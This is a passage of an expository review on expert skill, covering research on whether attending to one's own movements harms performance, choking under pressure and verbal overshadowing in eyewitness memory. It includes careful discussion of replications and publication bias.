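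Researchers can also use a recording of the real event to prompt an expert's memory. For *Getting inside the expert head* (2018), four expert leaders of trauma teams wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated ten critically ill patients. After each case, an interviewer went through the recording with the leader, who saw the room again from her own point of view. This comes close to meeting the criteria of immediacy and sensitivity in a setting where patients' lives are at stake. However, watching the recording could also lead her to invent a sensible reason for something she did without thinking. The recording allows a partial check on what she reports. If she says she was watching the patient's monitor, it shows whether she looked at it.

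## Whether attending to one's own movements harms experts

An expert who can't describe her movements may still be able to pay attention to them as she plays. To test whether this makes her play worse, researchers tell people what to attend to and measure how well they perform. Most of these experiments don't put participants under pressure, so nerves are unlikely to explain the results.

A drop in performance could still have several causes. Suppose our golfer putts worse when she has to report on her stroke. Attention to the stroke may have disrupted it, as the explicit monitoring account predicts. Answering any question might have distracted her. Or this question may have shifted her attention from something she needed, such as the distance to the hole, to a useless detail. The strong claim, that thinking about an action makes an expert worse at it, needs evidence that the attention itself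 causes the drop.

### Putting and dribbling

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues compared attention to a movement with attention to something unrelated. In their first experiment, 21 experienced student golfers putted from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away on an indoor carpet, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape. After 20 practice putts, they took 20 in which they had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club head came to rest. They took another 20 while listening to a series of tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. The order of these two tasks varied between golfers.

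During practice, the ball stopped an average of 15.1 centimetres from the target. With the tones, the average was 13.7 centimetres, a difference that could be due to chance. When the golfers watched the club, the average was 19.4 centimetres, clearly worse than in either of the other conditions. The difference between the club and tone conditions was 1.26 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

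The golfers missed fewer than one in 25 of the tones they were listening for, so they could putt well and still answer questions. But the two tasks didn't compete equally with the stroke for attention. A golfer took about ten seconds over each putt, including assessing it, and a target tone came about once every eight seconds. If the stroke took one second, a target tone fell within it on only about one putt in eight, whereas the club task concerned the stroke on every putt. However, the golfer said "stop" only after the ball had gone, so speaking can't have disturbed the stroke, though getting ready to speak might have.

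The second experiment is the soccer study that O'Grady used against Montero. Ten students with an average of 13 years' competitive experience and ten near-beginners, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could. They used only the right foot on some runs and only the left on others. In one condition, a tone sounded at unpredictable moments, and the player said whether she had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of her foot. In the other, she listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever she heard it. Their average times, in seconds, were:

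| Players and foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Beginners, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

The practice runs always came first, so players may have been faster later simply because they had warmed up. Comparing attending to the foot with listening for the word is fairer, since the order of those runs varied. Experienced players took 1.8 seconds longer with the right foot when they attended to it, but 1.2 seconds less with the left. Beginners tended to be faster with either foot when they attended to it.

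This experiment is much more informative than the putting one because it also tested players using their left foot. The same players heard the same kind of tone and gave the same kind of answer whichever foot they used, so if answering had been the problem, it should have slowed them with both feet.

Even with the reversal, the question may have drawn the players' attention to the wrong place. Less skilled players often look down at the ball, so Beilock and her co-authors used sounds for the second task instead of pictures, which earlier studies had used. An experienced player may also need to watch the ball when she uses her weaker foot, so a question about that foot would do little harm. When she uses her stronger foot, she may normally look ahead to the next cone, and a question about that foot would draw her attention away from the cone.

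The times also don't quite fit the explicit monitoring account. When experienced players attended to their feet, they were 1.4 seconds faster with the weaker foot than with the stronger one. If attention makes a player control her stronger foot step by step, as she presumably already controls her weaker one, she should be about equally fast with both. Perhaps she was slower with the stronger foot because she hadn't controlled it that way for years. But each average comes from two runs by each of ten players, so the exact sizes of these differences don't deserve much weight.

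### Batting at a virtual ball

The psychologist Rob Gray made the two kinds of question more alike in batting experiments published in 2004. As Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain describe in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, players swung a bat at a virtual ball that approached on a screen at one of two speeds. A tone sounded at a random moment. In one condition, players said whether the tone was high or low. In the other, they said whether the bat was moving up or down when it sounded. Both questions had two possible answers.

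Experts hit as well as usual while judging the tone, but worse while judging the bat. Novices hit worse while judging the tone, and judging the bat made no difference to them. The bat question can't have hurt the experts simply by being harder to answer, because then it should have hurt the novices too. Gray's explanation of such results in ASU News' *To hit or not be hit, that is the question* matches the explicit monitoring account.

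*From attentional control to attentional spillover* (Beilock and Gray, 2012) used a similar design for putting, which removed the earlier golf experiment's timing problem. In both conditions, golfers heard a sound during the stroke and judged either its pitch or whether it came nearer the start or the end of the part of the swing they were in. Experts putted least accurately when they had to judge when the sound came in the swing. Together with the left-foot result, these experiments are good evidence that answering questions isn't what harms experts.

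Gray also measured where batters' attention went when nobody directed it. He offered experts $20 if they and a teammate both improved by 15%, and told them that the teammate had already done so. Under this pressure they hit worse. They also became better at judging which way the bat was moving, but no better at judging the tone, which suggests that they were paying more attention to their swing. Christensen and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, so the batters may have started paying attention to the bat because they were missing the ball.

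In another batting simulation, Castaneda and Gray (2007), in *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance*, had highly skilled college players and less skilled ones attend to the movement of their hands, the movement of the bat, irrelevant tones, or the ball as it left the bat. The highly skilled players hit best when they attended to the ball and worst when they attended to their hands. The less skilled players hit better when they attended to their hands or the bat than when they attended to the tones or the ball.

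This comes close to testing the divided view of control. Experts hit best when they attended to the result of the swing and worst when they attended to a part of the movement. The part also mattered, since the hands and the bat both belong to the swing but experts hit worse when they attended to their hands. But the ball leaves the bat only when the swing is nearly over, so experts may have hit well when attending to the ball because this helped them, or because nothing required their attention until then.

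### Attention to the body and attention to its effects

Gabriele Wulf, who studies how people learn movements, has argued since 1998 that people should attend to the intended effect of a movement (an external focus) rather than to their bodies (an internal focus). Hohagen and Immerz (2024), in *Focus of attention in musical learning and music performance*, describe her first experiment, in which people practised on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that slides from side to side. She told one group to press on the outer foot and another to press on the outer wheels. The two instructions call for almost the same action, yet the group told to press on the wheels made wider movements, both during practice and in a later test. That group also did better than people given no instruction about where to focus.

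Wulf and her colleagues later proposed the constrained action hypothesis to explain such results. In both this hypothesis and the explicit monitoring account, conscious control of the body causes much the same disruption, but Wulf applies her hypothesis to beginners as well as experts. Beilock's beginners and the less skilled batters did better when they attended to the movement, which is evidence against extending the hypothesis to beginners.

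The two research traditions also distinguish harmful from harmless attention differently. The golfers in Beilock's first experiment watched the head of the club, which isn't part of the body. Wulf's supporters often count the club as an external focus, yet the golfers putted much worse than when they listened to tones. This doesn't contradict Wulf, because the golfers weren't also tested while attending to their arms, which might have made them putt even worse. But it does mean an external focus can harm an expert's performance if it is on a step in the movement.

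Chua, Jimenez-Diaz, Wulf and colleagues (2021) combined several dozen studies in a meta-analysis, *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*. They concluded that an external focus was better than an internal one for both performance and learning, regardless of age, health or skill. They also found that focusing on a distant effect, such as the flight of a ball, was better than focusing on a near one, such as the movement of a club.

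Chua and her co-authors measured the benefit of an external focus with a statistic called *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. For learning, they found a *g* of 0.58. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who learned with an external focus would outscore a randomly chosen person who learned with an internal focus about 66 times in 100.

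McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the same data. They were worried that researchers and journals publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. A simple example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an instruction has no effect at all, and many teams test it with 15 people in each group. The *g* they find will vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of

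√(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.37.

About half the teams will find a benefit. If journals publish only those results, the average published *g* will be 0.37 × √(2/π), or about 0.29. So even though the instruction had no effect, the published studies would show a slightly larger benefit than the 0.26 that Chua and her co-authors found for performance.

Larger studies reveal the bias. With 60 people in each group, chance results vary half as much, and the average published *g* falls to about 0.15. The published effects shrink in proportion to their standard errors, so a line through a plot of effect against standard error reaches zero where the standard error is zero. If the instruction had a real effect, the line would usually be above zero at that point.

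McKay and his co-authors used this kind of regression along with models of other ways in which results might go missing. They fitted 36 models and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. These were the estimates of *g* before and after correction:

| What the studies measured | Chua and colleagues | McKay and colleagues | 95% credible interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.17 |
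| Retention, or doing the task again later | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| Transfer to a changed task | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.62 |
| Muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 | −0.35 to 0.69 |
| Distant against near external focus | 0.22 | −0.01 | −0.38 to 0.30 |

Chua and her co-authors had concluded that no amount of publication bias could reduce the benefit to zero, because the average of the results that weren't significantly favourable still showed a benefit. This reasoning holds if journals favour only significant results in the expected direction. If journals also prefer results that are nearly significant, or that merely point in the expected direction, the remaining results are biased too. In the reanalysis, models with this sort of bias fitted the data better.

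The correction is much more convincing for performance than for learning. The performance data fitted an average effect of zero almost six times as well as the alternative. For retention the ratio was only 1.3, and the interval still includes a benefit larger than the original estimate. A correction based on study size can also go too far if small studies had larger effects for a good reason, such as more careful instructions. So Wulf may still be right about learning, but these studies no longer give much reason to think that an external focus generally improves performance.

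An average near zero can also occur when there are real effects in both directions. McKay and colleagues estimate that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If the effects follow a normal distribution around 0.01, the true effect would favor external focus by more than 0.1 in about 41% of studies and internal focus by more than 0.1 in about 39%. Nobody knows why the effect varies this much. Some of the variation may come from flaws in the studies, and researchers have no validated way to check whether participants focused on what they were told to.

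The reanalysis doesn't directly concern the experiments that compared attention to a movement with attention to tones or words, because tones and words aren't effects of the movement. But those experiments were also small. A study of ten experienced players can detect only large differences, so if small studies with weaker results go unpublished, the published differences will be too large. The same pattern has appeared in putting, dribbling and batting, so publication bias is unlikely to explain all of it. However, Beilock and Gray carried out much of this work themselves, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

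### Relevant and irrelevant details

If attending to the foot or the bat really harms experts, it might do so only because they have no use for that information. Christensen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Montero. A driver has to be aware of the cars around her, but she would probably drive worse if someone told her to look for red cars and identify their make. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that drivers shouldn't notice other cars.

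Hohagen and Immerz mention a similar objection that critics have made to Wulf's experiments, which is that external instructions seem better because they usually direct people to information relevant to the task, while internal instructions often don't. They reviewed 15 studies of musicians and singers, with 401 participants in all, and found no consistent advantage for either kind of focus. We would expect this if relevance matters more than whether something is inside or outside the body. A singer's breathing, for example, is internal but matters a great deal to the sound. But the studies also used such varied instruments, instructions and measures that a consistent result would have been surprising.

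One experiment tests Polanyi's example of the pianist fairly directly. Participants played a short piece on the piano while attending to their fingers, the keys, the hammers or the sound. Those who weren't expert pianists played more evenly in a later test if they had attended to the hammers or the sound. Polanyi would have expected this of experts too, but the finding concerns only non-experts.

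None of these experiments cleanly distinguishes harm caused by attention itself from harm caused by attention to the wrong thing. Castaneda and Gray come closest, because they compared two parts of the swing, but nobody knows whether the bat is more useful for a batter to attend to than her hands or whether attending to it just disrupts her hands less. In a better experiment, researchers would first ask experts what they attend to when they play well. They would then ask about one of those details and about a useless detail of the same movement, at the same point in the movement and with equally easy questions. If both questions made the experts play worse, attention itself would be the likely cause. If only the question about the useless detail did, the experts would have been right to attend to the details they named.

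Measuring the movement could also help. If attention breaks up a batter's routine, her swing itself should change. If it only makes her miss something about the pitch, she might swing as smoothly as ever but at the wrong time. *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action* reviews research linking attention to changes in how variable a movement is, how the joints work together, how economical the movement is and how the performer controls it. This is some evidence that attention disrupts the routine, but it isn't decisive, because a batter who has lost track of the ball may also change her swing to compensate.

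Christensen and colleagues accept that the experiments show "convincingly" that unnatural attention to oneself does more harm than other distractions, but they doubt that we can learn much from this about what experts normally do. Gray's batters had to hit hundreds of balls that came at only two speeds, and a putt of a metre and a half on carpet is easy for a good golfer. If harder tasks need more cognitive control, as Mesh implies, an expert batter who can easily judge tones in the simulator might miss more often when doing so against an excellent pitcher. The experiments would then underestimate how much thought goes into expert performance, even if they correctly show that attending to one's own movements does harm.

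Beilock and her co-authors don't conclude that experts should stop thinking either. They cite research by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman in which attending to goals and results hurt people still learning a skill but helped those who were better at it. They suggest that planning the next shot may help an expert both by improving the plan and by leaving her less attention for her movements. They also think watching a movement can be useful during practice, as it seems to have been for the javelin thrower.

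## Whether self-monitoring is what fails under pressure

If attending to her stroke makes a calm golfer putt worse, it might also explain why a nervous one misses. Pressure would only have to draw her attention to her stroke, as the explicit monitoring account holds that it does. On the distraction account, pressure fills her attention with worries, such as what her friends will think if she misses, and leaves too little for the putt. The two accounts make different predictions:

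| | Explicit monitoring account | Distraction account |
|---|---|---|
| What a nervous golfer attends to | Her stroke | Her worries |
| Tasks that should suffer most | Practised movements that run automatically | Tasks that need a lot of working memory, such as mental arithmetic |
| Effect of an unrelated second task under pressure | It may help, by taking attention off the stroke | It should make things worse |
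| Practice that should protect her | Putting while self-conscious | Putting while distracted |

A tournament could affect the same golfer in both ways, so evidence for one account doesn't refute the other. But the two accounts conflict over what causes a particular failure. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people under pressure putted better if they also had to count down from 100. The explicit monitoring account easily explains this result, but the distraction account can explain it only if counting replaced worries that were taking up even more attention.

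### Self-consciousness and learned rules

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister made an influential case for explicit monitoring in 1984. He had people play a game in which they rolled a ball along two rods, and those he told to attend to their hands did worse than those he told to attend to the ball. In other experiments, people also did worse when he put them under pressure with competition or rewards. Attending to the hands and being under pressure each hurt performance, but this doesn't show that pressure hurt it by making people attend to their hands.

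Baumeister also found that habitually self-conscious people choked less than others, and suggested that they were used to watching themselves perform. Masters's theory implies nearly the opposite. *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that people more inclined to reinvest are more likely to control their movements consciously under pressure, which should make them choke more. If self-consciousness can explain either result, comparing personalities is a poor way to test the account.

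Masters ran a more direct test in 1992 by teaching beginners to putt. One group studied written instructions. Another got no instructions and had to call out random letters while putting, which left little attention for working out rules of their own. After 400 practice putts, Masters tested both groups under pressure. The group without instructions kept improving, while the group with instructions did not.

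This is what reinvestment predicts, since a golfer can't go back to rules she never learned. However, the first group no longer had to call out letters under pressure, which could have made putting easier. When Lew Hardy and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 1996, they had some people keep calling out letters under pressure, and those people still improved. But learning without rules had made Masters's group worse at putting during practice, so they had more room to improve. Also, nobody in either group was an expert after 400 putts.

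### Practising in front of a camera

Beilock and Carr's *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001) reports four experiments. The first two examined what golfers remember. Participants described how to putt in general and then described the putt they had just taken. Experienced golfers gave fuller general descriptions than novices but less detailed accounts of the particular putt. When the experienced golfers used an oddly shaped putter, they remembered more about individual putts.

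Shiffrin and Schneider's theory would explain this, because people quickly forget what they don't attend to, and the odd putter probably made the golfers attend to their strokes again. This suggests that a golfer can know how she generally putts and have little idea of what she did a moment ago. But when she describes a putt, she may also leave out whatever went as usual, which is most of a routine putt. Her poor memory of a putt also doesn't show that paying attention would have spoiled it.

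The other two experiments were about pressure. In one, which Scientific American reported at the time, 54 beginners learned to putt in one of three ways. Some practised normally. Some listened to recorded words as they putted and had to repeat one of them, as Discover's *Why we crack under pressure* describes. The rest practised in front of a video camera, after Beilock and Carr told them that a golf professional would criticise their performance. Beilock and Carr then offered everyone money for putting better. The people who had practised normally or with the words putted worse under this pressure, while those who had practised on camera putted slightly better.

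This is good evidence for the explicit monitoring account, because if distraction were the problem, practising with a distraction should have protected people. In the final experiment, pressure did no harm early in practice. It did harm people who had practised normally, but only after many more putts, as we would expect if only automatic skills are vulnerable.

The camera may instead have protected people by getting them used to putting while nervous, since being filmed for a professional's verdict makes most people nervous. That practice would help whether nerves do harm through self-monitoring or worry. The distracted group heard words on a tape, which is not much like worrying, so they may never have practised with the kind of distraction that pressure causes.

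Beilock and Carr also had people practise sums with letters, such as A + 2 = C, and found that pressure didn't harm their performance. They took this as further support for the explicit monitoring account, since such sums have no automatic sequence of movements to disrupt. But people who have practised a sum enough can recall the answer, as in Logan's theory, and then need little working memory, so the distraction account doesn't predict much harm either.

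### Being watched and having something to win

Real pressure usually has several sources. A golfer may have a crowd watching her and a prize to lose. *Choking Under Pressure: Multiple Routes to Skill Failure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) proposed that being watched (monitoring pressure) draws attention to the steps of a task, while having something to win or lose (outcome pressure) causes distracting worries. On this view, both accounts of choking are right, but about different situations.

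They tested this by having students sort pictures of coloured shapes into categories A and B. In one version, a simple rule worked, such as putting red shapes in A and green ones in B. People find such a rule by trying one idea after another, which takes working memory. In the other version, three features of the picture each counted as +1 or −1, and the picture belonged in A if the total was above zero. If green, square and single count as +1, and red, circular and double as −1, then a single green circle scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and belongs in A. A single red circle scores −1 and belongs in B. This kind of rule is hard to work out in words from examples, so psychologists think people learn it by gradually associating pictures with responses, much as they learn a movement.

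Outcome pressure hurt people's learning of the simple rule, while being watched hurt their learning of the one that is hard to put into words. In a further experiment, being watched also hurt performance on a task in which people responded to a sequence, which they can learn without being able to describe it. The distinction helps explain why a reward had made people better at learning hard-to-describe categories in an earlier study by Markman and colleagues. The reward may have drawn their attention away from a process that works better without attention.

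These experiments separate the two kinds of pressure well, but most of them study people learning a new task. Those learners resemble experts only if gradual association works like a practised movement. The rule is also easier to state than it looks. A picture belongs in A if it has at least two of the three +1 features, and a student who noticed this could have used it deliberately.

Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, describe a test with a real movement, in which Soleimani Rad and colleagues had people return table tennis serves while quickly choosing which shot to play. Outcome pressure worsened only their choices, and being watched worsened only their shots. If control is divided between levels, different kinds of pressure may disrupt different levels. But Pennanen and Oksama also cite two results that don't fit. In one study, being watched hurt people's performance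 on a standard test of attention, and in another, outcome pressure alone hurt simple movements. The pressure in Beilock and Carr's putting experiment was also outcome pressure, since it came from money.

In their own experiment, Pennanen and Oksama had 30 students track four moving pointers on a screen and click a button whenever a pointer reached its target. Each student did this alone, alone with a reward to win, and with an experimenter filming from behind. Because the task takes constant attention, the researchers predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that the reward would lower scores and filming would not. But students averaged 126 points alone, 128 with the reward and 124 on camera, differences that could easily be due to chance. Where they looked on the screen didn't change either.

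Pennanen and Oksama then examined the 15 students whose pupils had widened most under pressure, a sign of stress. These students averaged 136 points alone but only 109 on camera. The main difference was that they clicked too early more often, but they divided their gaze between the pointers as before. Pennanen and Oksama suggest that being watched made the students self-conscious about using the mouse, which disrupted their fine movements without distracting them from the task.

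That may be right, but the students as a whole lost less than three points on camera. If half of them lost 27, the other half must have gained about 22. The camera may have hurt those it made nervous and helped the rest, but differences like this also turn up by chance when researchers divide a small group after seeing the results. Pennanen and Oksama call the finding tentative for this reason. They had also chosen the task because they thought it didn't depend on automatic skill, and reconsidered only afterwards. Nervous students may also have clicked early because they found it harder to hold back, without paying any attention to their hands.

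### From pressure to attention to failure

For self-monitoring to explain choking, pressure has to make people monitor their movements, and that monitoring has to make them perform worse. Sullivan and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 29 studies, with 904 participants in total, that put people under pressure and measured their performance and how consciously they controlled their movements. Many studies reported several results, and Sullivan and colleagues counted how many results agreed with this explanation. They classified people as experts only in sports.

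| Prediction | All results | Results for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure harms performance | 53% of 80 agreed | 43% of 14 |
| Pressure increases conscious control | 64% of 56 agreed | 45% of 22 |
| The change in conscious control is linked to the change in performance | 42% of 12 agreed | None of 2 |

The link between the two changes matters most, because pressure has many effects and some of them, such as blushing, don't make a golfer miss. If the explicit monitoring account is right, golfers who think more about their strokes under pressure should be more likely to putt worse than golfers who don't. Suppose that 64 golfers in 100 think more about their strokes under pressure and 53 in 100 putt worse. Even if the two changes are unrelated, about 34 golfers will show both by chance (0.64 × 53), and they will look like good examples of the account.

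The 12 results that bear on this come from only six studies, and pressure both harmed performance and increased conscious control in just two of them. In one, people stood under a threat to their balance, and those whose attention shifted more towards their movements also showed larger changes on two of three measures of posture. In the other, novice darts players threw worse and showed brain activity that some researchers associate with conscious control, but the two changes were unrelated. Only the study of standing, then, supports the full claim that pressure harms performance by increasing conscious control.

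In two of the six studies, both of experts, researchers ran formal mediation tests to estimate how much of the effect of pressure came through a change in conscious control. Neither test found any such effect. Among 53 tennis players, pressure made serves less accurate without making players attend more to their technique, and distraction accounted for the loss. This is evidence against the explicit monitoring account, at least for tennis serves. The other study is less relevant to choking, since its 50 golfers' putts finished closer to the hole under pressure. The golfers also reported less conscious control, but the improvement apparently came from changes in effort and heart rate.

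Counting results this way can make a real link look weaker than it is, because small studies often miss real effects. If conscious control and performance were unrelated and researchers reported every result, only about one result in 40 would be statistically significant in the predicted direction. Five of the 12 results were, although two of those five came from a ball-bouncing task in which pressure improved performance.

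The figures for the other two predictions may be too high. In several studies, people walked on raised platforms and researchers counted slower walking as worse performance, though slowing down at a height is sensible. Of the 56 results on conscious control, 20 are changes in how people moved, which researchers took as signs of conscious control. Without those 20, the share that agreed with the prediction falls from 64% to 58%, just below the 60% that Sullivan and colleagues required for positive support.

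Sullivan and colleagues also excluded experiments like Masters's, which manipulated conscious control or how people learned. Such experiments are better evidence that self-monitoring can cause failure, because the researchers decide who monitors what. The studies they included, such as Gray's experiment with batters under pressure, are better evidence of what people do when nobody tells them what to attend to.

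### Monkeys that miss the jackpot

Choking may not require much self-consciousness. Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly to a target and hold it there for 0.4 seconds (*Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, 2021). A cue at the start of each trial showed the size of the reward. On 5% of trials the reward was a jackpot, ten times the medium reward. The monkeys succeeded more often for large rewards than for small ones, but their success rates fell by 25%, 10% and 17% between large rewards and jackpots.

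Smoulder and colleagues tested one monkey further to find out why. When a large reward was made as rare as the jackpot, or the jackpot was made as common as the other rewards, performance fell only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance. So neither surprise nor the size of the reward alone was enough to explain the effect.

With a jackpot at stake, all three monkeys covered less of the distance in the first, fast part of the reach and spent longer homing in on the target. They therefore fell short or ran out of time more often. Smoulder and colleagues think explicit monitoring explains this best, because the monkeys seemed to rely too much on sensory feedback. But all three also moved before the signal more often, which looks more like excitement than caution.

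The monkeys had no verbal rules to reinvest, and they sat alone in a dark room without an audience. If they were monitoring themselves, they must have been doing something simpler than a self-conscious golfer does, such as slowing down to check where the cursor was. A monkey could do that by watching the target closely, without attending to its arm. Too much caution hurts performance mainly when time is short, yet one monkey also failed more often at jackpots in a slower task with a generous time limit. These results fit a broad version of the explicit monitoring account, in which any extra checking counts as monitoring, but they don't support the idea that choking comes from thinking about oneself.

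### Professionals at decisive moments

Professional sport has much higher stakes than most experiments. Smoulder and colleagues calculated that National Football League kickers made 75% of regular-season field goals from 40 to 55 yards between 2001 and 2019. When less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game, they made 66%. But opponents try to block kicks, and they may try harder at the end of a close game.

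In darts, nobody interferes with the throw. Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives, Performance and Choking in Darts*, analysed 29,381 matches between professionals, amateurs and young players. A match consists of games called legs, in which players take turns to throw three darts and race from 501 points down to exactly zero. Klein Teeselink and his co-authors looked at how often players finished a leg when a single good dart was enough. The pressure was greatest when the leg would decide the match for either player and the opponent also needed only one dart. This is how players did at their first chance to finish a leg:

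| Players | Average success rate | Change under the greatest pressure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 52.8% | −2.5 (could be chance) |
| Amateurs in a British county championship | 47.3% | −8.0 |
| Amateurs in a regional league | 46.5% | −4.6 |
| Young players | 36.3% | −9.4 |

Ötting and colleagues found no average effect of pressure in 32,274 turns by 122 professionals, but only 559 of those turns came from deciding legs. Even if every finish had been equally difficult, chance could have shifted the success rate in those 559 turns by about four percentage points either way. So the professionals could have got 2.5 points worse in deciding legs without anyone being able to tell.

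Professionals choked less than amateurs and young players, though they should choke most if pressure harms automatic skills most. Defenders of the explicit monitoring account have two good replies. People who choke easily may never become professionals, as Ötting and colleagues point out. Professionals also spend years throwing in front of crowds and cameras, which may protect them as filming seemed to protect Beilock and Carr's beginners. The match records don't include what players attended to, so they can't show whether either reply is correct.

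The amateurs are hard for DeCaro and colleagues to explain. The opponent, if no one else, is watching throughout a match, so a deciding leg mainly adds outcome pressure, which on their view shouldn't harm a well-practised throw. Perhaps an amateur's throw still takes enough attention for worries to disrupt it. Or perhaps having more to lose also makes players watch themselves, in which case the two kinds of pressure are harder to separate in a match than in a laboratory.

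Furuya, Ishimaru and Nagata (2021), in *Factors of choking under pressure in musicians*, gave 258 pianists a questionnaire about what happens to them when they play difficult, well-practised pieces on stage. A statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways produced eight groups, including attention to the audience, failures of memory and feeling rushed. Questions about paying too much attention to one's own playing didn't fit into any group, and Furuya and colleagues took this as a sign that distraction explains musicians' choking better than such attention does. But the method drops any question whose answers don't vary along with the answers to others, so it could also have dropped these questions if nearly all the pianists had paid too much attention to their playing.

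## Whether describing a memory or a skill makes it worse

In the experiments on golfers and batters, any harm from paying attention to a movement occurred while they were performing. A golfer can also describe her putt afterward, when there is no stroke left to interrupt. Psychologists have found that putting a memory into words sometimes makes it harder to use, an effect they call verbal overshadowing. They first found it with faces, and most of the evidence is still about faces.

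### The bank robber's face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then looked at eight photographs, including one of the robber, and had to pick him out or say he wasn't there. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes report in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* that 39% of the people who had described the robber identified him, compared with 64% of those who hadn't.

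Describing the robber lowered the group's rate of correct identifications by 25 percentage points, or nearly two-fifths, though people usually call this a 25% drop. The result surprised psychologists because going over something in words normally helps people remember it. It also worried them because the police routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. Later studies gave mixed results, and one critic suggested that the effect might come from journals publishing only the studies that found it.

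### Two rounds of replication

For *Registered Replication Report* (2014), many laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and a plan registered in advance. One round had 31 replications and the other had 22. The table shows the share of people who identified the robber in the original experiments and in the replications.

| When people described the robber | Original: no description | Original: description | Replications: no description | Replications: description |
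|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | 71% | 49% | 55% | 51% |
| 20 minutes later, just before the line-up | 64% | 39% | 54% | 38% |

The average drop was 4 percentage points when people described the robber at once (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2) and 16 points when they did so after 20 minutes (12.1 to 20.5).

Nobody had planned to compare the two timings. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, explains that he checked the instructions for the first round but failed to notice that they put the description before the 20-minute wait instead of after it. This order was close to that of another of the 1990 experiments, but not the famous one. The first round was nearly finished when he learned of the mistake. He objected that later research had found the largest effects when people waited before describing a face and then went straight to the test. The replication team agreed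 to a second round with the original timing before analysing any results, so the decision was not a reaction to a disappointing finding.

Schooler concluded that verbal overshadowing is real and that selective publication can't explain it. The second round strongly supports him. He also accepted that the effects were smaller than in his own studies, and called this an example of the "decline effect", in which findings shrink as people repeat them. The ordinary explanation is that a small study is more likely to get noticed if luck has exaggerated its result, and later studies don't have the same luck. Schooler thought this might be enough, but wrote that he still felt something else was going on because several of his other findings had weakened in the same way, though the ordinary explanation predicts that too.

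The two rounds don't show why timing matters, because moving the description changed both how long people waited to describe the robber and how long they then waited to see the line-up. Mickes and Wixted point out in *On the applied implications of the “Verbal Overshadowing Effect”* that neither order is much like a police investigation, because witnesses rarely describe a criminal seconds after the crime or see a line-up seconds after describing him.

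Describing a face can even help people remember it if the timing is different. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw a series of faces and later recognised them better if they had described each one as soon as it disappeared than if they had counted backwards instead. In one such experiment, the test included faces that combined the eyes and mouth of one person with the nose and face shape of another. People who had described the original faces were better at accepting or rejecting these mixtures as instructed, which suggests that they remembered more about the faces.

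### Three explanations

One explanation is that the description replaces the memory. A witness who has written "thin face, brown hair" may compare the photographs with her words instead of with the face she saw. If the words are wrong or vague, she will do worse. Wilson and colleagues found some support for this when they gave other students the descriptions and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Of 63 students who read a description written straight after the video, nine picked him. Of 65 who read one written 20 minutes later, only two did, fewer than would be expected from guessing. The later descriptions also used fewer of the words that distinguished him from the other men. So a witness who relies on a late description may be using one that fits somebody else better, though a difference between nine students and two is weak evidence.

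A second explanation is that describing a face leads people to process faces in an unsuitable way. They normally recognise a face as a whole, including how its parts relate to each other. Words are better suited to separate features, such as the size of a nose, and a witness who has just spent five minutes describing features may go on looking at features in the line-up. Flegal and Anderson cite two experiments that favour this view. In one, people recognised a face less well after describing a different face, and in the other, after describing a car. Neither group had described the face they had to recognise, so a poor description of it could not have misled them. Researchers have also often found little connection between how accurate a description is and how much harm it does, which counts against the first explanation. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*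 reports no such connection in either children or adults.

The third explanation is that witnesses become more reluctant to choose. Someone who struggles to describe a robber may realise how little she remembers and become cautious, so she says he isn't there even though she could have picked him out if pressed. The replications fit this explanation, because describing the robber led more people to say he was absent but did not lead more people to pick the wrong man.

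### What a line-up with the culprit in it cannot show

The robber's photograph was in every line-up, both in 1990 and in the replications, so witnesses who answered "not there" were always wrong. Lower accuracy could therefore mean that witnesses remembered less or only that they were less willing to choose. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers also need line-ups in which an innocent suspect replaces the robber.

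Suppose that 100 witnesses in each of three groups see a line-up with the culprit, and another 100 in each see one with an innocent suspect instead. These counts are invented:

| Witnesses | Pick the culprit when he is there | Pick the innocent suspect when the culprit isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no description | 60 | 12 |
| Gave a description and became more reluctant | 45 | 6 |
| Gave a description and lost some of their memory | 45 | 15 |

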